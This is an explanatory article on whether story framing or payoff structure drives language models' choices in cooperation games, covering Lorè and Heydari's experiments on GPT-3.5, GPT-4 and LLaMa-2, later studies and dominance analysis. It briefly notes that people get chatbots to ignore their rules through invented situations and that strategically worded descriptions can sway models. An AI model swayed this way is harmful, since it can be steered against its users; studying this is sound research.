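# Story context and payoff structure in language models' choices in cooperation games

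## What are the story and the payoff structure of a game?

A cooperation game is a mathematical model of a situation in which two parties each choose whether to do something that benefits the other. Researchers have had people play such games since at least 1950, and they now also use them with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researcher describes a situation in writing, asks the model to pick one of two actions, and records the answer. The description includes a story and a payoff structure. The story is the setting, the roles and the relationship, such as two chief executives before a meeting or two friends settling on a rule. The payoff structure is what each player gets for each pair of actions, and especially how those outcomes rank.

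A researcher can change the story or the payoffs while keeping the other fixed, then compare how much each change affects the model's choice. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) made the first direct comparison. The story affected GPT-3.5's choices more than the payoffs did, while the reverse was true for GPT-4. Interpreting such results takes a little game theory, because one has to know what counts as a change in payoffs and what a player who cared only about payoffs would do.

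### Four games from four numbers

Each player chooses C (cooperate) or D (defect) without seeing the other's choice. The games here are symmetric, meaning the players could swap places without changing the payoffs, so four numbers define the payoff structure. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. In each cell below, the first payoff goes to the player choosing the row.

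| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays C | R, R | S, T |
| Player plays D | T, S | P, P |

The ranking of the four payoffs determines the game. Lorè and Heydari used 10, 5, 3 and 2 in every game and changed only the outcomes they were assigned to, so their games are easy to compare. The next table gives one player's points, and the other player's follow by symmetry.

| Game | Ranking | Both C (R) | C against D (S) | D against C (T) | Both D (P) |
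|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

A player's best reply is the action that earns them the most points given the other player's action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns 10 points and cooperating earns 5. Against a defector, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. Defecting is the dominant action because it earns more whatever the other player does. If both players follow this reasoning, they get 3 points each, when mutual cooperation would have given them 5 each. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own.

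Harmony, which Lorè and Heydari call Prisoner's Delight, is the mirror image of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating earns 10 rather than 5 against a cooperator and 3 rather than 2 against a defector, so cooperation is dominant and there is no dilemma. The game is a useful check because a model that defects always earns fewer points than it would by cooperating.

The other two games have no dominant action. In Snowdrift, also known as Chicken, two drivers are stuck behind a bank of snow. Each would rather the other did the shovelling, but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck. The best reply is to defect against a cooperator (for a payoff of 10 rather than 5) and cooperate with a defector (3 rather than 2). In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The best reply is to cooperate with a cooperator (10 rather than 5) and defect against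 a defector (3 rather than 2).

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of high-stakes scenarios for language models, notes that there are 12 strategically distinct kinds of symmetric two-action games without ties. In the four games above, a player gets 10 or 5 if the partner cooperates and 3 or 2 if the partner defects. The word "cooperate" fits all four because cooperating always benefits the other player, even in games where it is a mistake for the player who does it.

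In Lorè and Heydari's Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players earn 10 points in total when both cooperate but 12 when only one does, so the goal of maximizing the combined score gives a model no simple reason to cooperate. Many definitions of the game rule this out by also requiring that 2R exceed T + S, a condition that all 490 Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios in Cobben and colleagues' benchmark meet.

### The mixed equilibrium, and why it is a weak benchmark

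The Prisoner's Dilemma and Harmony each have one equilibrium. Snowdrift has two in which one player cooperates and the other defects, and the Stag Hunt has two in which both players make the same choice. Players who cannot talk have no obvious way to settle on one of the two. Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt also each have a third, mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose at random with fixed probabilities.

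A player is willing to randomise only if both actions pay the same on average. Let *q* be the probability that the other player cooperates. In Snowdrift:

- cooperating earns 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 + 2*q* on average;
- defecting earns 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 8*q*.

The two are equal when 6*q* = 1, so *q* = 1/6. In the Stag Hunt:

- cooperating earns 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 8*q*;
- defecting earns 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 + 2*q*.

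Again, *q* = 1/6, because with these four numbers, cooperating in one game earns a player exactly what defecting earns in the other. The two games therefore give the same equation with its sides swapped. For any payoffs, *q* = (P − S) / (P − S + R − T).

Lorè and Heydari compare the models' choices in both games with this mixture, though they note that always playing one action can also be part of an equilibrium. But a model that cooperated one time in six regardless of the payoffs would match the benchmark in both games without distinguishing between them.

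The games have opposite best replies on each side of 1/6. If the other player is more likely than that to cooperate, the best reply is to defect in Snowdrift and to cooperate in the Stag Hunt. A player who has no idea what the other will do, and guesses fifty-fifty, expects 4 points from cooperating and 6 from defecting in Snowdrift, and 6 from cooperating and 4 from defecting in the Stag Hunt. It is therefore sensible for this player to always defect in Snowdrift and always cooperate in the Stag Hunt, although neither choice matches the 1/6 benchmark. This Stag Hunt is also milder than the usual textbook choice between a risky stag and a safe hare, because at these payoffs the stag is the better bet even for someone quite unsure of their partner.

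### Three ways to change the payoffs

"Changing the payoffs" can mean reordering the outcomes, changing the gaps between them, or rescaling all the payoffs, and the theoretical prediction is different in each case.

Reordering the payoffs produces a different game. Swapping P and S in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives Snowdrift, swapping T and R gives the Stag Hunt, and making both swaps gives Harmony. Predicted behaviour should change accordingly, most of all between the Prisoner's Dilemma (never cooperate) and Harmony (always cooperate). But swapping P and S changes those payoffs by one point, while swapping T and R changes them by five, so a model that responds only to the larger swap may be responding sensibly to the amounts.

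The gaps between payoffs can change while their ranking stays the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, lowering T from 10 to 6 shrinks the gain from defecting on a cooperator from five points to one. Defection is still dominant, so the prediction for a single round is still no cooperation. In Snowdrift, the same cut raises the probability of cooperating in the mixed equilibrium from 1/6 to 1/2, which seems reasonable, since there is less to gain by exploiting a cooperator. In the Stag Hunt, lowering R from 10 to 6 makes cooperation less attractive, yet the equilibrium probability of cooperating also rises to 1/2. It would be odd to expect a person or a model to behave that way. In this game, the probability is better understood as how confident a player must be that their partner will cooperate for cooperating to be worthwhile. That threshold is naturally higher when the reward for mutual cooperation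 is smaller.

Rescaling multiplies every payoff by the same positive number. Changing payoffs of 10, 5, 3 and 2 to 100, 50, 30 and 20, for example, leaves their ranking and the best replies unchanged. The mixed equilibrium also stays the same, because the multiplier cancels out of the formula. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes such a test as varying the stakes of a Prisoner's Dilemma while keeping its strategic structure fixed. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) extended the test to ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. They stress that the predicted effect is exactly zero. Such a precise prediction is rare in research on prompts, because for most changes of wording nobody can say how much a model should react.

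These predictions assume that players never make mistakes. Economists also have theories of noisy choice, in which people make mistakes that lose a lot of payoff less often than mistakes that lose little. In those theories, both the gaps between payoffs and their overall scale can affect choices.

### One matrix, two stories

The payoff structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma is older than its story. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in early 1950, with payoffs but no story. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of the prison sentences to make the game easier for an audience of psychologists to follow.

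Any number of other tales would fit. Here are two that Lorè and Heydari used, much condensed:

> You run a firm and will soon meet the head of another firm. Relations between the two firms are neutral. Before the meeting, each of you must secretly choose business strategy C or D. You want the most profit for your firm, counted in points.

> You and a friend must each pick one of two codes of conduct, C or D, without consulting each other. You want whatever is best for the friendship and fits your own values, as measured in points.

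After either story comes the same text:

> If you both choose C, you each get 5 points. If one of you chooses C and the other chooses D, the one who chose C gets 2 points and the one who chose D gets 10. If you both choose D, you each get 3 points.

A story can also give the ranking without any numbers. In one of Cobben and colleagues' scenarios, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or press ahead with them. The minister's outcomes, from best to worst, are pressing ahead while the rival holds back (T), mutual restraint (R), an arms race (P), and restraint while the rival presses ahead (S). When two people classified 30 of the benchmark's scenarios by game from the text alone, they agreed on 26.

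Standard theory predicts the same choice from the executive and the friend, because best replies depend on the payoffs and the payoffs have not changed. In Lorè and Heydari's words, "context should not matter". This holds only if the stated points capture everything the player cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the subject in terms of players' preferences, or utilities, and the stated points are only a stand-in for those. The traditional prison story makes the preferences explicit. Kuhn (2025), in *Prisoner's Dilemma*, begins with two arrested bank robbers and stipulates that both care far more about their own freedom than about their accomplice.

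Small departures from the condition can change the game. Suppose the friend in the second story counts each point the other player earns as half a point of their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, lone defection 10 + 1 = 11, lone cooperation 2 + 5 = 7 and mutual defection 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. The ranking is now T, R, S, P, so this player is in Snowdrift. Or suppose the friend is indifferent to the other player's points but would give up 6 of their own to avoid betraying someone who cooperated. Then T falls from 10 to 4, below R, and the player is in a Stag Hunt. In both cases cooperating can be the best reply, even though the prompt still shows a Prisoner's Dilemma.

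So a model that cooperates with a friend and defects against a rival firm has not necessarily reasoned badly. 

Weibull (2000) pointed out in *Testing game theory* that when human subjects appear to violate an equilibrium prediction, the experiment rejects a set of assumptions about their preferences, rationality and knowledge together, without showing which one failed. Lorè and Heydari can reply that their prompts tell the model to seek the highest score in points, but the friends story also defines that score as the good of the friendship, so it changes the player's goal along with the setting.

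The same condition applies to rescaling. Han and colleagues say their prediction of zero holds only if the stated penalties are the player's whole utility and their numerical form makes no difference to the choice. Their prompts also contain a criminal interrogation and a line such as "You are selfish", and neither grows when the penalties do. If the payoffs are multiplied by ten for the friend who would give up 6 points to avoid a betrayal, T is worth 100 − 6 = 94 and R is worth 50. The scruple is now too small to change the friend's choice, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again.

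### From a prompt to a cooperation rate

A language model chooses each next word at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can yield C on one run and D on the next. Researchers therefore send the prompt many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and report the cooperation rate, which is the share of runs in which the model chose the cooperative action.

Lorè and Heydari put the story in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and the payoffs in the user's message, which asked for a single letter in reply. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, to 0.8. They ran each of the 20 combinations of five stories and four games 300 times, for 6,000 answers per model. If a hypothetical model chose C in 60 of 300 runs as an executive and in 210 of 300 as a friend, its cooperation rates would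 be 20% and 70%, and the story effect would be 50 percentage points. Payoff sensitivity is the difference in cooperation rates when the payoffs change and the story stays the same. With 300 runs per condition and rates near 50%, a difference of less than about 8 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

More runs reduce only that kind of error. Three hundred answers to one business story give a precise estimate of the model's response to that wording, but another business story might get a different response. The labels could also affect the answers, because a model trained on text about game theory may recognise "C" and "D" as the usual letters for cooperating and defecting. Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, addressed both problems. For every combination of topic, world (real or imaginary) and relationship, they had a language model write 100 different stories around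 a Prisoner's Dilemma. They presented each story twice, each time in a fresh context, and swapped which of the answers A and B stood for cooperation. Their cooperation rates therefore average over many wordings of a situation, whereas Lorè and Heydari's is a precise estimate for one wording.

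## What did the first direct comparison find?

Lorè and Heydari tested three models current in 2023: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's LLaMa-2. Only GPT-3.5's choices depended more on the story than on the payoffs. GPT-4 responded mainly to the payoffs, except when the other player was a friend. LLaMa-2 responded strongly to both, but somewhat more to the payoffs.

The work first appeared as a preprint, then in *Scientific Reports* in August 2024 as *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024). The design and main findings stayed the same, but some of the detailed results and the conclusion changed. The preprint called language models "unfit for strategic interaction". The journal article still says they are not perfectly rational players, but adds that they could be effective aids to human decision-making, or even substitutes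 for it.

### Five stories for four games

Lorè and Heydari put the games inside stories for two reasons. First, a model trained on a great deal of writing about the Prisoner's Dilemma can give the textbook answer when the game is named, even if it couldn't solve the same problem without the name. Second, they pointed out that people often get chatbots to ignore their rules by inventing a strange but believable situation, so it matters how far a description can sway a model.

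Each story had to make sense with all four games, so they kept the stories general.

| Story | The model's role | The other player | What the points measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | National delegate | Delegate of a nation with neutral relations | Economic or geopolitical gain |
| Business | Chief executive | Head of a firm with neutral relations | The firm's profit |
| Environment | Head of a leading company | Head of another leader in the same industry | The company's interests and public image |
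| Team | Employee | Colleague and slight acquaintance | The employee's own chances of promotion |
| Friends | Friend | Friend | The good of the friendship and fit with personal values |

In every story, the two players decide separately, cannot communicate, meet only once and have the same kind of goal as each other. But the stories differ in several ways at once. For example, the teammates know each other, as the friends do, but each teammate wants a promotion, while the friends want what is best for the friendship. If a model treats a teammate and a friend differently, the cause could be the relationship, the goal or the wording.

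Another drawback of the general wording is that no story explains what C and D are. In the environmental story, the head of the company chooses between policy C and policy D, and nothing in the text identifies the greener one. A model can identify the cooperative action only from the points in the next message or from the familiar letters themselves. Lorè and Heydari made C the cooperative action in every run, so their results cannot show which clue a model used. A large story effect is also not a sign that the model ignored the payoffs, because a model that cooperates with a friend because of the story may still have used the payoffs to identify the cooperative letter.

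The message with the payoffs ended with instructions to aim for the highest possible score, think step by step, and reply with exactly one letter. Lorè and Heydari describe this as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which often improves the answer. But these models could reason step by step only in the text they wrote, and a one-letter reply leaves no room for that. Lorè and Heydari also capped replies at 50 tokens (short pieces of text) for the two GPT models and 8 for LLaMa-2, which would have cut off most attempts to reason. The experiment therefore measured the models' immediate answers. In a few separate runs, Lorè and Heydari dropped the one-letter rule and asked for explanations, but they treat the results only as illustrations.

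They set the temperature at 0.8 partly because it was close to ChatGPT's usual setting and partly because it let a model mix its answers in Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt, where either action can be right.

### Cooperation rates in two of the stories

In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) estimated cooperation rates for the business and friends stories from the charts in the journal article's supplement, without running any models themselves. The table gives their estimates as percentages, each based on 300 answers. Only the payoffs change along a row, and only the story changes between a model's two rows.

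| Model | Story | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Business | 9 | 13 | 17 | 19 |
| GPT-3.5 | Friends | 32 | 34 | 34 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | Business | 0 | 0 | 82 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | Friends | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMa-2 | Business | 3 | 14 | 57 | 86 |
| LLaMa-2 | Friends | 91 | 93 | 100 | 100 |

The readings are not exact. For each story, a standard significance test on them finds three pairs of games that GPT-3.5 played differently, but the journal article reports one. Small gaps in the GPT-3.5 rows therefore deserve little weight, but an error of a few points would not matter for the jumps of 80 or 90 points in the other rows.

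The friends and business stories are also the two one would expect to differ most. All three models tended to cooperate more in the friends story than in the others, although GPT-3.5 still defected in most of its runs there. Business was among the least cooperative settings for GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, so for those two models the table shows close to the largest story effect in the experiment.

Lorè and Heydari ran no version without a story, so their data can't be used to tell whether the friends story raises cooperation, the business story lowers it, or both. Cobben and colleagues later ran such a control on newer models, giving them 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas with only the payoffs. The vast majority of the models defected, which is the equilibrium action. This makes it more likely that the friends story, rather than the business story, moves GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 away from their usual choice, but the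 evidence is only suggestive because it comes from other models.

### GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5 mostly defected. In the business story, its cooperation rate was only about 10 percentage points higher in Harmony, where defecting is always a mistake, than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating is. In the friends story, its lowest and highest rates differed by 11 points. Switching from the business story to the friends story raised cooperation by 17 to 24 points, depending on the game, so even the smallest effect of changing the story was larger than any effect of changing the payoffs. The regression in the journal article likewise ranks all five stories above all four games for this model.

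The payoffs had some influence. In the environmental story, GPT-3.5 cooperated more in the Stag Hunt and Harmony than in the other two games, and the summit story showed the same pattern more weakly. In the business and team stories, only one pair of games differed significantly. Among friends, the only significant difference was between Harmony and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Harmony gives the clearest evidence that something was wrong with how GPT-3.5 played. The model defected in about four runs out of five as an executive and in more than half as a friend. Each time, it earned at least one point less than it would have by cooperating, and five less if the other player cooperated. Defecting in Harmony also lowers the other player's score, so neither selfishness nor generosity can explain it. Lorè and Heydari call it a lapse in rationality at best and spitefulness at worst, and they found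 that the model made simple arithmetical mistakes when they asked it to explain its choices.

Much of the low cooperation in all four games could also come from a tendency to answer "D", since D meant defection in every run. Such a tendency could not explain the difference between the business and friends stories. Swapping the letters in half the runs would have shown whether it affected the results, and Robinson and Burden later did this with their own answer labels.

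In the business story, GPT-3.5, the least strategic of the three models, cooperated in 13% of Snowdrift runs and 17% of Stag Hunt runs, close to the mixed-equilibrium probability of 1/6 in both games. The match is probably accidental, since GPT-3.5 cooperated at nearly the same rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Harmony, where the correct rates are 0% and 100%.

GPT-3.5 is the model that supports the claim that story outweighs payoffs, but the claim only compares the sizes of the two effects, and both were small in GPT-3.5. Averaged over the four games, changing the story from business to friends raised its cooperation rate by 21.5 points, compared with 54 for GPT-4 and 56 for LLaMa-2. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues score models on how little their choices change between the two stories, with 1 meaning no change. GPT-3.5 is the most stable at 0.97, ahead of LLaMa-2 at 0.73 and GPT-4 at 0.65.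 (They shrink every effect by 30% as a precaution, which raises all three scores but does not change the order.) They note that GPT-3.5 scores high because it rarely cooperates in either story.

### GPT-4

In four of the five stories, GPT-4 generally cooperated when mutual cooperation earned 10 points (the Stag Hunt and Harmony) and defected when betraying a cooperator earned 10 points (the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift). Its answers were rarely mixed. In the team story, its choices did not differ significantly between the two games in either pair.

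The other stories produced small departures. In the business and summit stories, GPT-4 cooperated somewhat less in the Stag Hunt than in Harmony (82% versus 100% for business, as shown in the table). In the environmental story, it cooperated more in Snowdrift than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both departures came in games without a dominant action, where a player has to guess what the other will do and a story might reasonably affect that guess.

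Lorè and Heydari conclude that GPT-4 recognises only two of the four games. They had expected a perfectly rational player to treat all four differently, whatever the story. That is hard to defend because Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt have the same mixed equilibrium with these payoffs.

GPT-4's split also matches the best replies of a player who thinks its partner has more than a 1/6 chance of cooperating. So a player who fully understood all four games, and had no special reason to distrust its partner, would divide them the same way.

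A model could do just as well with a cruder method, picking the letter that might earn the largest number in the message. That number, 10, goes with C in the Stag Hunt and Harmony and with D in the other two games, so this shortcut gives the right answers without considering the other player. Lorè and Heydari used the same four numbers throughout, so their results can't distinguish the shortcut from real calculation. Different numbers could, such as a Stag Hunt with R = 10, T = 9, P = 8 and S = 0. The largest number still goes with cooperating, but against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating earns 5 points on average and defecting earns 8.5, so a model using the shortcut would cooperate while a model that calculated the averages would defect.

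The friends story almost stopped GPT-4 from using the payoffs. As an executive in the business story, it never cooperated in 300 runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma or 300 of Snowdrift, but as a friend it cooperated in about 99% of runs of both games. The difference between its lowest and highest cooperation rates across the four games fell from 100 percentage points in the business story to about 1 in the friends story. The story made no difference in Harmony, but this tells us little because GPT-4 was already cooperating every time in the business story.

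In the journal article, Lorè and Heydari ask readers to treat departures from the equilibrium as sensitivity to context rather than irrationality. This seems fair for the friends story, in which a high score represents a healthy friendship. They also warn that people could manipulate these models through clever descriptions of a situation, and that a model may not detect that an opponent chose the description strategically. This warning is in tension with their suggestion that such models could stand in for human decision-makers, since an adviser that goes from never cooperating to almost always cooperating while the payoffs stay the same would need close supervision.

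GPT-4 counts as payoff-driven because four of the five stories produced nearly the same split. If the comparison had used only the business and friends stories, story context and payoff structure would have looked about equally influential.

### LLaMa-2

LLaMa-2 distinguished between the games more finely than GPT-4 did. In the business, team and summit stories, its cooperation rates differed significantly across all four games, from lowest in the Prisoner's Dilemma to highest in Harmony. In the environmental story, its rates in the Stag Hunt and Harmony did not differ significantly. In the friends story, neither those two games nor the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift differed significantly from each other, which left the same two groups of games as GPT-4 had in most stories.

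Moving from the business story to the friends story raised LLaMa-2's cooperation by 88 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 79 in Snowdrift, 43 in the Stag Hunt and 14 in Harmony. The decline across games partly reflects a ceiling, since LLaMa-2 already cooperated in 86% of Harmony runs as an executive and could gain at most 14 points. The environmental story also encouraged cooperation, and in the preprint it ranked second to the friends story for this model.

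Lorè and Heydari think LLaMa-2 is better than GPT-4 at telling strategic situations apart. They argue that a player that mixes its answers in Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt may have recognised that either action can be justified there. But they acknowledge that LLaMa-2 sometimes cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and defected in Harmony, two games where there is nothing to be unsure about, and that a sophisticated player should not depend so heavily on the story.

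A simpler explanation is that the models respond to the payoffs but make random mistakes. Against a partner who cooperates half the time, cooperating earns 3 points less than defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 2 less in Snowdrift, 2 more in the Stag Hunt and 3 more in Harmony. A player who responds to these differences but often makes mistakes, especially when the difference is small, will cooperate least in the Prisoner's Dilemma and most in Harmony, with the other two in between. LLaMa-2's cooperation rates in the business story follow this order. GPT-3.5's do too, but they differ much less between games. GPT-4 could be responding to the same payoff differences with fewer mistakes, in which case its all-or-nothing answers would reflect greater consistency rather than a cruder understanding.

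The shared temperature setting does not rule this out. Temperature rescales a model's existing probabilities, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will still repeat it at 0.8, while one with more evenly spread probabilities will vary. LLaMa-2's mixed answers might come from a grasp of the game or from uncertainty about it, and 300 single-letter answers do not show which.

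### Follow-ups on later models

A direct replication would give newer models the same 20 combinations of story and game and compare the cooperation rates. The closest follow-ups have changed the design, and each answers a somewhat different question.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), from the same laboratory, used the same four kinds of game with four fairly small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2). They fixed two of the first experiment's problems by including a neutral description alongside five stories about business, the environment, social life, teamwork and international relations, and by calling the actions A and B. But A was always the cooperative action, so a habit of answering "A" could still be mistaken for cooperation.

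Lorè and colleagues also had a different aim in the later test, which was to measure how often each model switched its action from one round to the next. Pairs of models played ten rounds against each other, with and without a short exchange of messages beforehand. Without messages, Qwen switched 94% of the time and Granite 92%. In Harmony, both Qwen players alternated on every round in 591 of 600 pairs. Cooperating was the better choice in every round, so the failure that Lorè and Heydari saw in GPT-3.5 was not unique to that model, although the later test involved small models and repeated play.

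This pattern also shows that cooperation rates can mislead in repeated games. A model that alternates between cooperating and defecting cooperates 50% of the time in every game and every story, so it would appear to ignore both. Lorè and Heydari avoided this problem by starting each run afresh. But the main results of the later experiment cannot show whether story or payoffs mattered more to whether these models cooperated, because that experiment was about switching.

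*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) is closer to the original question. It describes an experiment that combined different games with different moral settings in nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The settings included reporting under a contract, environmentally friendly production and privacy protection, alongside a base condition. Scores for how morally each model acted differed markedly between games. They also differed between settings, and most models scored highest in the contract setting and lowest in the base condition.

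Both influences therefore appeared again in models released well after GPT-4, though with a different kind of story. Lorè and Heydari gave the actions C and D no content, whereas a setting about privacy or honest reporting gives the actions moral meaning, and so provides a reason to choose one of them that doesn't depend on the payoffs.

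## How should the weights of story and payoffs be compared?

Comparing the weights of story and payoffs requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can change which one matters more. Lorè and Heydari used dominance analysis, a statistical method (unrelated to dominant actions) that divides a regression's success at predicting the answers among its predictors. Their ranking is the same whether one averages the results or adds them up for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but not for LLaMa-2. With any method, the ranking also depends on which stories and payoffs the experimenters chose.

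### Dominance analysis step by step

Lorè and Heydari began with a logit regression for each model, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome. Its predictors were nine indicators, one for each game and one for each story. An indicator equals 1 in the runs that used that game or story and 0 in all other runs. The regression adds a number for the game to a number for the story and converts the total into a probability *p* of cooperating:

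> ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = constant + game effect + story effect

The next ingredient is a measure of how well the predictions fit the answers. Lorè and Heydari call theirs R² without saying which version they used. They cite Luchman (2021), in *Determining relative importance in Stata using dominance analysis*, which describes a command for the statistics program Stata. When Luchman (2013), in *Update to - domin - available on SSC*, announced a new version of that command, he wrote that it uses McFadden's pseudo-R² for logit regressions, so this is probably the measure behind their numbers:

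> pseudo-R² = 1 − ln L(regression) / ln L(no predictors)

Here L is the probability that a regression assigns to the model's whole set of answers. The measure is 0 if the predictors are useless and approaches 1 if they make every answer nearly certain.

How much an indicator improves the fit depends on what the regression already contains. For example, the friends indicator might improve the fit by 0.10 on its own but by only 0.06 after a second indicator, while the second adds 0.05 on its own but 0.01 after friends. Dominance analysis averages each indicator's improvement over both orders, which gives 0.08 for friends and 0.03 for the other indicator. The two scores add up to 0.11, the fit of the regression with both.

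With nine indicators the principle is the same, but there are many more orders. The friends indicator can join any of 256 combinations of the other eight. The method computes the gain in fit for each combination, averages the gains separately for each number of indicators already present (from none to eight), and then averages those nine averages. For *n* predictors, the score of predictor *x* is:

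> C(*x*) = [G₀(*x*) + G₁(*x*) + … + Gₙ₋₁(*x*)] / *n*

Gₖ(*x*) is the average gain from adding *x* to a regression that already has *k* other predictors. Averaging first within each *k* and then across the values of *k* keeps the middle-sized regressions from dominating the result. There is one way to add the predictor *friends* to an empty regression but 70 ways to add it to a set of four, so the first gain gets a weight of 1/9 and each of the 70 gets 1/630.

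Luchman (2024) works through the same procedure for four predictors in *Relative importance analysis for count regression models* and notes that the scores always add up to the fit of the full regression. Luchman points out elsewhere that the scores are also an instance of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings according to what each member adds on average.

### The scores for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2

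The preprint lists nine scores for each model. The table below gives the total for each group and the averages per game and per story, which Lorè and Heydari compared.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma and Harmony | 0.006 | 0.346 | 0.169 |
| Snowdrift and Stag Hunt | 0.004 | 0.285 | 0.056 |
| **All four games** | **0.010** | **0.631** | **0.225** |
| Friends story | 0.016 | 0.161 | 0.091 |
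| Other four stories | 0.025 | 0.085 | 0.141 |
| **All five stories** | **0.041** | **0.246** | **0.232** |
| Full regression | 0.051 | 0.877 | 0.457 |
| Average per game | 0.003 | 0.158 | 0.056 |
| Average per story | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.046 |

The stories account for about 80% of the fit for GPT-3.5, and the games account for 72% of it for GPT-4. For LLaMa-2, the totals for stories and games are nearly equal, with the stories slightly ahead. Lorè and Heydari report that games matter more for this model, because the average game scores higher than the average story. But the averages differ only because they divided the games' total by four and the stories' total by five. A sixth story that LLaMa-2 treated much like the business one would probably have lowered the average per story further without making the model any less sensitive to stories.

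The total is the better summary, since the question is about stories and payoffs as a whole. Luchman (2015), in *Determining subgroup difference importance with complex survey designs*, recommends a cleaner method, entering all the indicators for one factor as an inseparable set. This would give two predictors, game and story, with one score each, probably close to the totals in the table. Lorè and Heydari give no standard errors for the scores, so LLaMa-2's gap of 0.007 is best treated as a tie.

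The friends story accounts for 65% of GPT-4's story total, 38% of GPT-3.5's and 39% of LLaMa-2's. A large part of what looks like a general sensitivity to stories is therefore a response to this one story.

A single game's score reflects how much it helps a prediction to know whether a run used that game or one of the others. A low score therefore doesn't show that the game's payoffs had little effect on the model's choices. In LLaMa-2, Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt together score a third as much as the other two games because the model's results in them were middling, so knowing that a run used one of them does little to improve a prediction.

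GPT-3.5's total pseudo-R² of 0.051 for story and payoffs together is compatible with a nontrivial story effect. Pseudo-R² measures how well individual answers can be predicted, and those stay uncertain even when the cooperation rate is known exactly. Suppose one story produces cooperation in 10% of runs and another in 30%. The second story triples cooperation, yet a regression that fits both rates exactly has a pseudo-R² of only about 0.065. GPT-3.5's average rise of 21.5 points between the business and friends stories is close to this 20-point difference. By the scores in the table, however, stories contribute six times as much to predicting GPT-4, the supposedly payoff-driven model, as to predicting GPT-3.5.

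Luchman recommends dominance analysis for predictors that overlap, for outcomes without a readable scale, and for factors with many categories. Only the last applies here, and only weakly. Every story appears equally often with every game, so the two factors don't overlap, and a cooperation rate is already easy to read. In this experiment the method mainly provides a single number for each factor, which simpler measures can also provide.

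### Two measures, two rankings

One simple alternative is the range, the difference in percentage points between the highest and lowest average cooperation rates. Another is the share of variance, which uses all the rates instead of only the highest and lowest. The cooperation rates below are invented to show how the two measures can give different results.

| Story (invented rates) | Prisoner's Dilemma | Harmony |
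|---|---|---|
| Business | 10% | 50% |
| Summit | 10% | 50% |
| Environment | 10% | 50% |
| Team | 10% | 50% |
| Friends | 55% | 95% |

Changing the payoffs raises cooperation by 40 points in every story, and changing from any other story to friends raises it by 45 points in both games. By range, then, story matters more. Payoffs matter more by variance, accounting for 55% of it across the ten rates, compared with 45% for story, because the other four stories produce identical rates and most changes of story therefore have no effect.

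Both measures are valid. The range describes how far a story can shift this model's choices, which matters to someone worried about manipulation, while the variance share describes how much the stories in this particular set differ from one another. Dominance scores are closer to the variance share.

If we add a sixth story, about two siblings, that produces the same rates as the story about friends, the range is still 45 points for stories and 40 for payoffs. But the variance shares reverse, to 53% for stories and 47% for payoffs, even though the model's behaviour is the same and only the list of stories has changed.

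### Choosing the stories and the payoffs

The same thing happens with real data. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues estimated each model's cooperation rates in four games, each presented with a business story and a friends story. The variance among a model's eight rates can be divided into three parts: the difference between the two story averages, the differences between the four game averages, and the interaction, which is how much the effect of the payoffs depends on the story.

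| Model | Story | Payoffs | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 87% | 11% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| LLaMa-2 | 58% | 26% | 16% |

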